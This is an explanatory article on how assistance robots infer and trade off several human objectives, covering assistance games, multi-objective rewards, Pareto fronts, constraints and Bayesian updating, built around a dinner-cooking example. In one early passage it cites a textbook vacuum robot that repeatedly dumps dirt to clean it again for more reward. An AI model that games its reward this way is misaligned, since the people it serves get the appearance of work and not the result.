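# How Robots Can Infer and Balance Several Human Objectives While Helping with Long Tasks

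## The assistance problem and a dinner-time example

Robot assistance, a field of robotics and artificial intelligence, studies machines that help people with tasks they have already decided to do, such as cooking a meal or clearing a storeroom. It draws on decision theory, machine learning and the psychology of how people read one another's actions. Most of its results so far come from simulations and short laboratory studies, and very few from robots working in homes.

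A *goal* is an end state the person is working towards, such as a laid table. An *objective* is one thing the person cares about along the way, such as finishing soon or keeping quiet. People usually have several objectives for how they reach a goal. Each objective has a *weight*, a number that expresses how much it matters to the person, and the weights usually sum to 1. The assistance problem is that the robot has to act well according to these weights without being told what they are.

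### Dinner while a child sleeps

A parent is making dinner with the help of a kitchen robot while a child sleeps in the next room. The parent would like to eat soon and would like the child to stay asleep. The robot can do its share of the work in three ways, with fictional scores out of 10, where higher is better:

| Plan | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A: food processor, extractor fan, everything at once | 10 | 2 |
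| B: hand tools, one pan at a time | 2 | 10 |
| C: some machines, used sparingly | 5 | 5 |

The best plan depends on how the parent would trade minutes against noise, and there is more than one defensible way to rank plans by two scores.

If the parent's whole instruction is "as fast as possible", the robot picks plan A, which has the lowest quiet score on the list. If the instruction is "as quiet as possible", it picks plan B, which has the lowest speed score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that this happens quite generally. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an agent maximises a stand-in for the person's utility that rises with some of those attributes and omits the rest. If the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent keeps moving resources from the omitted attributes to the included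 ones. A real robot may stop well short of that limit, but it still tends to reduce the attributes that its instruction leaves out.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives a physical example in which a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen scene with a cat and a stove. When the robot's starting information did not fully specify the concern about the cat, a standard method of learning from a person's comparisons still wrongly gave its top rankings, after ten questions, to routes that took the knife substantially closer to the cat.

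Longer tasks make the problem worse. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The reward looks sensible over one step, but over many steps the best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Instructions can also become outdated during a long task. "Be quick" may have been right at six o'clock, when the child was still up, but wrong by seven.

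Even a recent remark can call for different help on different days. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots in simulated weeks of family life, describes a resident who mentions that it is raining while tying their shoes by the door. The robot should fetch a rain jacket if the resident cycles to work, but it may have nothing to fetch if the resident drives. It can only tell how the resident travels from earlier mornings. All the leading AI models tested as the robot's controller had their lowest success rates in the set of episodes about several people at once, especially where residents' requests competed.

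Stating the priority explicitly seems to be a weaker fix for these problems than it sounds. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this approach on ten vision-language models (AI models that take in images as well as text) of the kind roboticists use as planners. The test used 8,707 household scenes in which the possible actions served different values, such as a hallway with a spill on the floor and a crying woman leaning against the wall. When the prompt told a model to prioritize a value that conflicted with its default preference, the model chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. The models had trouble both matching actions to values and departing from their defaults. The scenes were synthetic and the models only picked from a list of actions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real home.

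### States, actions, rewards and policies

Planning researchers model an evening like this one in terms of states, actions and rewards. A *state* describes everything that affects what can happen next, such as chopped onions in the bowl, an oven at 120 degrees and a sleeping child. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state. It moves the world to a new state, often partly by chance (running the food processor might wake the child one time in five). A *reward* is a number for how good a step was.

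A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may face. It therefore covers what to do if the child wakes up, whereas a recipe lists only the steps for an evening when nothing goes wrong.

*Discounting* sets how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 3.5; with γ = 1, it counts in full. A planner with a low γ favours immediate rewards, so in a long task it may skip the preparation.

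An agent that faces such a problem alone and can see the state is solving a Markov decision process. Assistance adds a second agent, and only one of the two knows the reward function.

### The assistance game

An *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a model in which a person and a robot share one reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it by the parts below, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) used essentially the same list ten years later.

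- $S$, the states the world can be in.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot. They can differ: perhaps only the robot can reach the top shelf.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the transitions, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and what both agents do.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible values of a hidden parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the person wants.
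- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which both receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior: how likely each starting state and each $\theta$ is before anyone has moved. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$, the discount.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ. The person sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state and act, both collect the same reward, and each sees what the other did. (Papers differ on who moves first. In the 2016 version the two act together; Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human go first.) A good pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the human and $\pi^R$ for the robot, is one with a high expected discounted return:

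$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human's policy may depend on θ. The robot's may depend only on what the robot has seen.

In the dinner example, θ could be the weight on quiet and $1-\theta$ the weight on speed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which a person wants office supplies and the reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. θ can also represent something much more complex than a weight. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it to represent the complete plan of a house that a player wants to build in Minecraft. That gives more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Finding good policies for games of any size is also a hard computational problem.

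The definition keeps θ fixed throughout the game, but reward also depends on the state, so a parent whose weights never change can still stop minding noise once the child is up. Sometimes the priorities themselves change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which θ may differ from one round to the next, and they prove that the person and robot can still learn to do nearly as well as an approximate benchmark. The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is set before play begins. It doesn't cover a parent who cares more about quiet tonight because the robot was so loud last night, and they show that learning faces fundamental limits in such cases.

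### From observer to participant

In 2007, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, described an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal and picks actions to lower the overall cost. The goal is the only part of the world the assistant cannot see. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) called this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Because later papers tend to cite the longer journal article of the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the model looks newer than it is.

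In the journal article's kitchen experiment, twelve computer science graduate students cooked on-screen dishes from eight recipes with an assistant that did not know which recipe they were following. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but Fern and colleagues barred it from pouring because pouring cannot be undone. Depending on how the assistant chose its actions, the students needed 54% or 64% fewer actions than the best unaided cook would have. These savings are large, but they come from a single session with a small and rather uniform group. The study also did not test trade-offs between objectives. Nearly every action carried the same penalty, so the assistant had to infer the dish but not whether the cook preferred speed or quiet.

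Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In its classical form, the robot watches an expert who acts as if alone, and applies what it has learned afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults with this as a way to make robots helpful. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee each morning and adopts the reward it infers will end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the *person's* reward. The second fault is more serious, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Classical inverse reinforcement learning can't account for these exchanges because it assumes the expert is acting efficiently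 and alone.

Once the robot is a participant, it acts while it is still uncertain. It can do something useful at the second step and still be learning at the tenth, and its actions affect what the person does next, and so what it can learn. Fern and colleagues already modelled this, but they assumed the person was oblivious to the assistant and treated the person as part of the environment. In CIRL, the human is a player too. Because both receive the same reward, a person who knows that the robot is unsure has a reason to show it what matters, and the robot has a reason to find out, without an added bonus for teaching or learning.

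### Belief and noisily rational choice

The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the values θ may have. It starts as the prior. Each action the person takes then shifts it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

A value of θ gains probability to the extent that it made the observed action likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can forget the rest of the evening's history. (The proof supposes that person and robot could agree on their policies beforehand, which families and kitchen appliances do not do.)

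The update needs a model of how a person with a given θ behaves. Perfect rationality is a brittle choice. If the parent once grabs the noisy pan by mistake, every hypothesis on which that was a bad move drops to probability zero and can never recover. The usual alternative is *noisily rational choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, trace to a standard model of choice in psychology and econometrics:

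$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here the score $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$, if θ is what the person wants. People choose better options more often, so bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. When β is near 0, choices are nearly random and carry little information. As β grows, they concentrate on the best options. The meaning of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

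Suppose the robot lets the parent pick the plan and considers just two kinds of parent, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about quiet. The quiet parent picks plan B 91% of the time if β = 0.5, but 49% of the time if β = 0.1. If the robot starts at even odds and sees the parent pick plan B, its belief in the quiet parent rises to 98% with β = 0.5 and 69% with β = 0.1. The robot's confidence after the same choice therefore depends on β, a number the designer had to assume. If the parent picks plan C, the robot's belief doesn't change, because C scores 5 for both kinds of parent.

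A belief can also spread over a continuous weight. In the office-supplies game, the robot starts with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the person can make two items. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. After the robot sees two staples, its belief is spread evenly from 0 to one third, with a mean of one sixth. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it will learn nothing more, its best move is to act on that mean and make 90 staples.

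People also depart from this model systematically. In another on-screen game by Fern and colleagues, where the assistant opened doors, some players kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. Fern and colleagues therefore used noisy rationality as a first guess and revised it as they saw more of each user's actions. They had no similar fix for goals missing from the list. The designer has to supply that list, and the robot cannot infer a goal that is not on it. The robot that considers only two kinds of parent will never conclude that this parent cares about both speed and quiet.

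### Three questions from the kitchen

The evidence about what the parent wants is limited and mixed. The parent has glanced at the clock twice and closed the kitchen door very gently. Each action fits more than one set of weights, and some of what looks like preference may be habit.

While the robot is unsure, it could start on plan A or plan B, but it might have to change course with half the vegetables already in the food processor. It could ask the parent, which would take some of the parent's attention and make a little noise. It could also rinse the lettuce, which suits everybody but makes little progress on dinner.

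A test of task completion would not show whether the robot helped, because dinner reaches the table under all three plans. Fern and colleagues counted the actions their users were spared. By that measure, a robot that saved the parent forty steps would score very well even if it woke the child.

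## Representing trade-offs between objectives

Counting spared actions reduces the evening to one number and leaves out the sleeping child. One remedy is to score each objective separately and decide later how to combine the scores. Researchers in multi-objective planning do this by changing only the reward in the Markov decision process.

### Rewards with several entries

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a *multi-objective Markov decision process* as one with the usual states $S$, actions $A$, transitions and discount $\gamma$, but with a reward function of the form

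$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad d \geq 2.$$

Each step returns a vector with one entry per objective. A minute of the food processor might return (3, −4), a gain in speed and a loss of quiet. The value of a policy π is then also a vector, the expected discounted total for each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

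Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector from the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one from the second, and so on.

With a single reward, any two policies can be ranked or are tied, but with a vector of rewards, often neither is true. In the dinner example, plan A scores (10, 2) on speed and quiet and plan B scores (2, 10), so the scores alone don't determine which plan is better.

The robot can still rule out some plans without knowing the parent's weights. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal plans together form the *Pareto front*. Suppose the robot also considers plan D, which is plan B with a blunt knife that bangs on the board, and D scores (2, 9). B dominates D, so the robot can drop D. It only has to assume that the parent prefers more speed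 and more quiet to less.

Plans A, B and C all pass this test. To choose among them, the robot needs a *utility function* $u$ that turns each plan's vector into one number, a step called *scalarisation*. In the assistance game, the hidden parameter θ can specify this function.

### What a weighted sum can miss

The usual utility function is a weighted sum. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on quiet, the plans score as follows:

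- A: $10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w$
- B: $2w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 8w$
- C: $5w + 5(1-w) = 5$

A and B tie at $w = 0.5$, where both score 6. At any other weight, one of them scores more than 6. C scores 5 at every weight, so it is never the best plan, although no other plan dominates it.

On a graph with speed on one axis and quiet on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through (6, 6), and C lies on the inner side of that line. A weighted sum can only pick plans on the outer edge, known as the convex hull, which is why it cannot pick C. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours solutions in the concave regions of a Pareto front.

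Yet some sensible people would choose C. A parent who judges an evening by its worse score gives A and B a 2 and C a 5. This parent wants neither a very late dinner nor a screaming child, and doesn't think a high score on one objective makes up for a low score on the other.

The mismatch also distorts what a robot learns. Suppose the robot assumes a weighted sum and noisily rational choice, and the parent picks C every night. Under that model, C is unlikely at every weight but least unlikely at $w = 0.5$, so each night makes the robot more confident that speed and quiet matter equally. At equal weights it ranks both A and B above C, so it chooses the wrong dinner.

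A designer who sets the weights by hand would face a related problem. The robot cooks by plan B at $w = 0.49$ and by plan A at $w = 0.51$, and no weight in between gives a moderately noisy kitchen. Hayes and colleagues describe this kind of tuning as a semi-blind process, and they compare two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable behaviour, while the later one tried several utility functions and found some better policies.

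Part of the trouble comes from how the options are scored. If the parent multiplies the two scores, A and B get 20 and C gets 25. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so an equally weighted sum also picks C if the scores are first put on a logarithmic scale. Rescaling an objective's scores without changing their order doesn't affect which options are Pareto-optimal, but it can change how a weighted sum ranks them. Choosing to give a hand-tool kitchen a 10 for quiet and a sparing use of machines only a 5 therefore already settles part of the trade-off.

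### One evening or the average of many

If the robot alternates between plans A and B each evening, its scores average (6, 6) over many evenings, which beats plan C on both objectives. A parent who applies the worse-score rule to the average therefore prefers alternation, 6 to 5. But the worse score on each evening is still 2, so a parent who applies the rule to each evening separately prefers C, 5 to 2.

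In general, let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of totals from one evening. The *utility of expected returns* averages first and applies the utility function afterwards. *Expected utility* applies the utility function to each evening and then averages:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) apply the utility function to the average returns, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) average the utility of each episode's returns. For a weighted sum the two are always equal, which is probably why the distinction is easy to overlook. For other utility functions they can favour different policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's expected returns are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but the first policy's utility is zero in every episode.

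The right formula depends on the person's situation. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commute. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones and the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well. The dinner case looks more like the strict employer, because a parent whose child wakes on Monday gets little comfort from a quiet Tuesday.

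This also limits the objection that weighted sums miss some plans. A parent who cares only about average results never needs plan C, because a suitable mixture of A and B does better. More generally, Hayes and colleagues report that if the robot may choose among policies at random, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to build an optimal mixture for any utility function that rises with every objective. The missing plans matter when the result of each run matters, or when people won't accept a mixture. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

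Judging each evening as a whole makes planning harder. Standard methods split the value of a long task into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This split fails with a non-linear utility function because the value of the next quiet minute depends on the evening so far. If dinner is already very late, more quiet does not raise the worse score, but after a noisy hour it may be the only way to raise it. The robot therefore has to keep running totals of speed and quiet as part of the state.

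A robot can also apply a utility function to each step before summing over the steps. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits obstacles. The harm rises steeply with the force of a single impact, so many gentle bumps don't add up to the harm of a crash. Noise near a sleeping child is partly similar, because one dropped pan can wake the child when an hour of quiet chopping would not.

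They argue that a single problem can need several timescales at once, and illustrate this with a simulated workplace. Three workers with different skill levels share three tasks of different toxicity over 30 days, and harm rises in an S-shaped curve with the dose. The policy trained on daily harm kept workers on fixed tasks that suited their skills. The policy trained on monthly totals rotated all three workers and kept them near the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The policy trained on long-run averages protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third. A policy trained on all three criteria together did the same to an even greater degree.

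Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer in their example needs more staff or better protection. Their set-up calls for caution because each criterion had its own learning algorithm, with only three random seeds, so the algorithms may explain some of the differences. The utility function also adds up the workers' outcomes, which allows one worker's outcome to be sacrificed to improve the others'.

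### Weights, priorities, thresholds and constraints

A weighted sum is one of several ways to tell a robot what matters. These methods require different information from the parent and can result in different dinners.

| Rule | What the person supplies | Example | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between objectives | Speed 0.4, quiet 0.6 | B |
| Strict priority | An order of importance | Quiet first; speed only breaks ties | B |
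| Minimum threshold | A level that is good enough, and the period it covers | Quiet at least 4 every evening, then speed | C |
| Hard constraint | Actions or states to rule out | Never two machines at once | B or C |

A weighted sum lets a gain on any objective make up for a loss on any other. This is often reasonable over one step, but small gains add up over a long task, and a robot can save enough minutes to outweigh waking a sleeping child. The exchange rate between objectives also stays the same after the child wakes, unless the designer has made the reward depend on the state.

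A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, is easy to state but very demanding to follow. If quiet ranks above speed and the robot measures noise finely, two plans hardly ever tie on quiet, so speed almost never affects the choice. The robot would take an extra hour to save half a decibel. In a long cooking task, there is nearly always a quieter way to do the next step, and the ordering would favor stopping altogether because that makes the least noise.

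Thresholds suit people who know what would be good enough but couldn't name an exchange rate. They fail when nobody has said what period they cover. "Quiet of at least 4 on average" permits the alternating robot, which averages 6 but scores 2 on every other evening. The constrained Markov decision process, a common formal version, has this weakness because it maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, that such guarantees may still permit violations in particular states. With a limit on the whole evening, a robot could instead use up its noise allowance on the onions and have none left for the extractor fan when the oil starts to smoke.

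Hard constraints apply to every action, however much the robot could gain by breaking them. One way to enforce them is a *shield*, a separate layer that checks each proposed action and blocks or corrects it if it violates a rule. The person doesn't have to name an exchange rate between objectives, but somebody has to write the rules well. If the oven counts as a machine under the rule "never two machines at once", the robot can't run the fan while the roast is in. Kim and colleagues explain that too many rigid rules can leave the planner with no valid plan, while too few let it satisfy every written rule and still miss a hazard that nobody wrote down.

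Combining the rules is often better than choosing one. The designer can use constraints for the few things the parent would never trade away, thresholds for what only needs to be good enough, and weights for the rest. The robot then uses the weights only to compare the plans that meet the constraints and thresholds.

### Learned preferences and unsafe actions

One way to teach a robot safety along with its other objectives is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is safer, and train the robot on their choices. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that this helps, including significant reductions in collision rates, but they conclude that it only biases the robot away from unsafe behaviour and doesn't rule it out by construction.

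A learned preference gives an unsafe action a low score, but the robot can still choose it if it overestimates the action's benefits or if the situation differs from those in the training data. If the robot picks actions with some randomness, there is also a small chance that it will choose the action despite the low score. These small chances add up over long tasks. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action, a 200-step task has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A working constraint removes the action before the robot compares scores, so the chance is zero at every step.

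That zero holds only within the robot's model of the world. In the case of the robot arm that carried a knife past a cat, a rule against moving blades near animals would have excluded the bad routes only if somebody had thought of the cat beforehand and the robot had recognised it. Constraints are the better tool for hazards that people can list in advance. Learned preferences offer some protection against hazards that people don't foresee, but they don't guarantee it.

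### Whether one scalar reward is enough

Can a single reward number represent several things that people care about in such different ways? Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it, such as perception, language and social skill. Their reward is a scalar, one number per step, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

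"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, the robot would need to recognise utensils, remember where they are and even encourage young children to make less mess. The paper adds that other rewards, such as a healthy-eating index or the user's positive feedback, would also produce perception, movement and similar abilities. Vamplew and colleagues reply that these objectives compete, and that an agent with a single scalar reward must either pursue one of them or combine them somehow.

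The two papers partly address different claims. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about how abilities arise, from the older "reward hypothesis" that scalar rewards can represent all goals. Assistance depends on the older claim, because a robot might become very capable by maximising either cleanliness or quiet, but that doesn't determine which robot the parent needs.

Vamplew and colleagues offer two mathematical objections to that claim. One is that a weighted sum can't select plans in the concave region, such as plan C. Other scalar rewards can, however. A designer can give the robot no reward during the evening and then a single reward at the end, equal to the worse of the two totals. The plans then receive 2, 2 and 5, and a robot that keeps track of the running totals will choose C. Mertens and colleagues cite a general construction of this kind for problems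 in which the outcome of each run matters.

The other objection is that no scalar can represent a strict priority ordering. This is true when the scores vary continuously. Each level of quiet would need its own interval on the number line to hold every level of speed, and the line doesn't have enough separate intervals for all the levels of quiet. With a finite list of plans, however, a large enough weight on quiet gives the same ranking as the strict ordering. For the three dinners, any weight on quiet above 5/8 and below 1 ranks them B, C, A, as the strict ordering does.

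A scalar reward is harder to design for the parent who judges the average over many evenings. If the robot receives its reward each evening, the expected reward of a coin toss between A and B lies between the rewards of A and B, yet this parent prefers the mixture to either plan alone. The designer would have to treat the whole month as one long task with a reward at the end. That is possible in principle, but the robot would have very little to learn from along the way, and Silver and colleagues themselves stress how much long tasks depend on intermediate feedback.

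The practical arguments for keeping the vector seem stronger than the mathematical ones. A robot that has learned policies for several trade-offs can switch as soon as the parent's priorities change, while one trained only on a combined number may have to learn again. Separate scores also make mistakes easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If it used a single number, it could report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, whereas with separate scores it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

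Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar rewards are sufficient for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. They also describe a scalar reward as a vector reward with one entry, so a method built for vectors covers both. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise puts single- and multi-objective learning in one framework, and notes that an agent that doesn't know the utility function in advance may need to find a set of policies. For an assistance robot, it makes sense to keep each objective's score separate for as long as possible, although the robot must eventually pick one plan.

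### Whether there are true weights to find

Everything so far supposes that the parent has some utility function, however complicated. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies this for many of the values that matter most. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure can rank them. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order. If the values have no such order, then there are no right weights to discover, and any utility function must suppress real conflicts, be inconsistent across contexts, or cover only a fragment of what people value.

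He counts assistance games among the methods that make this mistake, because they assume that the person has a utility function and try to estimate it. Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the error, because after enough observations some weights on the robot's list will fit better than others even if none of them describes the person.

Speed and quiet are perhaps too easy a case, since parents trade one for the other every night. A harder case is an old man who wants to go on cooking for himself but has burned his hand twice. He may find that neither independence nor safety outweighs the other, even though the two are not exactly balanced as plans A and B are at $w = 0.5$. If they were exactly balanced, slightly better oven gloves would settle the matter. If he is just as torn with the new gloves, neither a tie nor any precise weight correctly describes his state of mind.

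Spizzirri points out that keeping a Pareto front doesn't answer the objection, because the robot must eventually act on one plan from the front. It can choose by an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person, and he argues that asking about every decision doesn't scale.

The best reply is to give up the idea of true weights and treat weights as a provisional summary of how this person would choose among these plans tonight. The summary often needs very little precision. Any weight on speed below 0.5 favors plan B over plan A, so if the parent's attitude is vague but any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would describe it fairly, the robot can still choose plan B. The robot can keep a range of weights and act when every weight in the range favors the same plan. When the range includes 0.5, it doesn't settle which plan is better, and the robot has a specific question to ask the parent.

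The robot can show a person possible plans and their consequences without asking for weights. Hayes and colleagues call this decision support: the system works out a set of good policies and the person picks one, leaving the utility function implicit in the choice. The old man doesn't need to say how much risk of burns he would accept to stay independent. He can choose between two ways of making soup, and choose differently next week. Hayes and colleagues also describe how people can review and adjust the system, adding objectives they had missed. In their example, a city's traffic system treats pollution as one objective until somebody notices high levels around a school, and the designers then split the objective in two.

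Asking in this way scales better than Spizzirri allows, because the robot first discards dominated plans, then those that break a constraint, and then those that lose at every weight in the range. How many real conflicts would remain in an ordinary household is an open question. His own argument also gives this reply some support, since he places the danger in specifications that stop updating and accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a bounded, task-specific tool under outside supervision. A robot that helps with one dinner fits that description fairly well, and much better than one that lives with a family for ten years and slowly changes what they cook and who does the cooking.

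He also worries that what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. This matters less for a robot helping with dinner than for a machine that sets public policy, because the robot is helping the parent with the parent's own decision. It matters more when the objectives of two people in the house conflict, because one person's choice can't determine what the other is owed.

The reply is weakest when there is no time to ask. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If the system is too unsure which trade-off people would want, it should hand over the decision or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once on whatever ranking of objectives it has. Vamplew and colleagues would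 then have it report the incident so that the people responsible can review its actions and change the ranking.

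## Inferring objectives from behaviour, comparisons and language

A robot that keeps a range of possible weights can narrow it by watching what the parent does, asking the parent to compare plans, or taking instructions. In each case, it updates its belief about the weights using Bayes' rule.

### Updating a belief about the speed weight

Suppose the robot thinks the parent's weight on speed is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and that the rest of the weight is on quiet. It offers plans A and B, and the parent picks A. With β = 0.5, the update goes as follows:

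1. Score both plans under each weight. If the speed weight is 0.8, plan A scores 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.4 and plan B scores 3.6. If it is 0.2, the scores swap.
2. Turn the scores into the probability of the observed choice. A parent with a speed weight of 0.8 picks A with probability $e^{4.2}/(e^{4.2}+e^{1.8})$, or about 0.917. A parent with a speed weight of 0.2 does so with probability 0.083.
3. Multiply each probability by the prior and rescale so that the results sum to 1. The belief in 0.8 becomes 0.5 × 0.917 / (0.5 × 0.917 + 0.5 × 0.083), or about 0.92.

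If the parent picks A over B again the next evening, the robot's probability for the higher speed weight starts at 0.917 instead of 0.5 and rises to about 0.99. Each choice of A multiplies the odds on that weight by about 11, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount, so if the parent then picked B, the probability would return to 0.917.

The calculation treats the two choices as separate pieces of evidence. If the parent chose A both times because a guest was due at seven, the second choice gives the robot much less information than the calculation assumes.

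How much the robot learns also depends on which plans it offers. If the parent picks A over C, the probability that the parent's speed weight is 0.8 rises only to 0.72, because a parent with a speed weight of 0.2 would also pick A about a third of the time.

### How much each choice should count

The assumed β matters most when the person makes a mistake. If the parent's speed weight is really 0.2 and that first choice of A was a slip, the robot would assign the wrong weight a probability of 0.62 with β = 0.1 and above 0.9999 with β = 2.

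*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the robot's assumed β rises. It also argues that a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other. That second claim doesn't hold in every model. If the speed weight can be anything from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 makes the choice of A more likely than a weight of 0.8 does, so the best-fitting weight after one choice is an extreme one. The paper's simulations still support its practical advice to guess a low β when in doubt.

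In those simulations, artificial people gave feedback about routes through small grid worlds. The robot either assumed β = 1 or estimated β from practice tasks whose reward it already knew. It then tried to learn an unknown reward from five pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot that estimated β did much better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Setting β too low reduced performance far less than setting it too high.

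Guessing β too low does cause problems if the robot also chooses which feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were much more reliable when comparing routes than when demonstrating them. A robot that assumed β = 1 for all feedback underrated the comparisons and so chose worse requests.

β can also absorb some habits that aren't random. An estimated β improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments, but it didn't help with people who were too optimistic about their chances. Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, who had to demonstrate routes with slippery controls. Estimating β improved learning from these demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. Seven people in a grid world is a small test. A kitchen robot would also find it hard to set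 up the practice tasks, because someone would have to persuade the parent to cook for a while as if they had somebody else's priorities.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

The noisily rational choice model also applies to evidence that doesn't look like a choice. The robot treats what the person did as a choice from a set of options, and scores each option by the reward of the behaviour it represents. In a comparison, there are two options. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways of doing the task. When the person presses a stop button, the options are all the moments at which they could have pressed it.

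A robot can therefore learn a lot from one demonstration. A parent who cooks a whole meal, for example, makes dozens of small trade-offs between speed and noise. But a demonstration takes as long as the task, and steering a robot arm through the cooking is harder than cooking by hand. The robot also learns little about the options the person rejected. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of someone who always takes action *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. The robot learns that *a* is best, but not whether *b* is better than *c*, which it will need to know when *a* is impossible.

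A comparison can reveal at most one bit per answer, much less than a demonstration can, but it is easy to give and the robot can choose which plans to show. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better request depends on how reliable the person is. Demonstrations were the most informative when their simulated people were fairly rational, but comparisons were better when the people were very noisy. A noisy demonstrator often does something that would be equally likely under any reward, and the robot can avoid this in a comparison by choosing the two plans well.

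Physical corrections take little effort and come when something is going wrong, so they relate to a specific part of the plan. If the parent pushes the robot's arm down towards the counter, the robot can compare the new path with the old one and give more weight to whatever the new path does better. However, it can't tell why the parent pushed. The parent also has to stand next to the robot, which defeats some of the purpose of having help.

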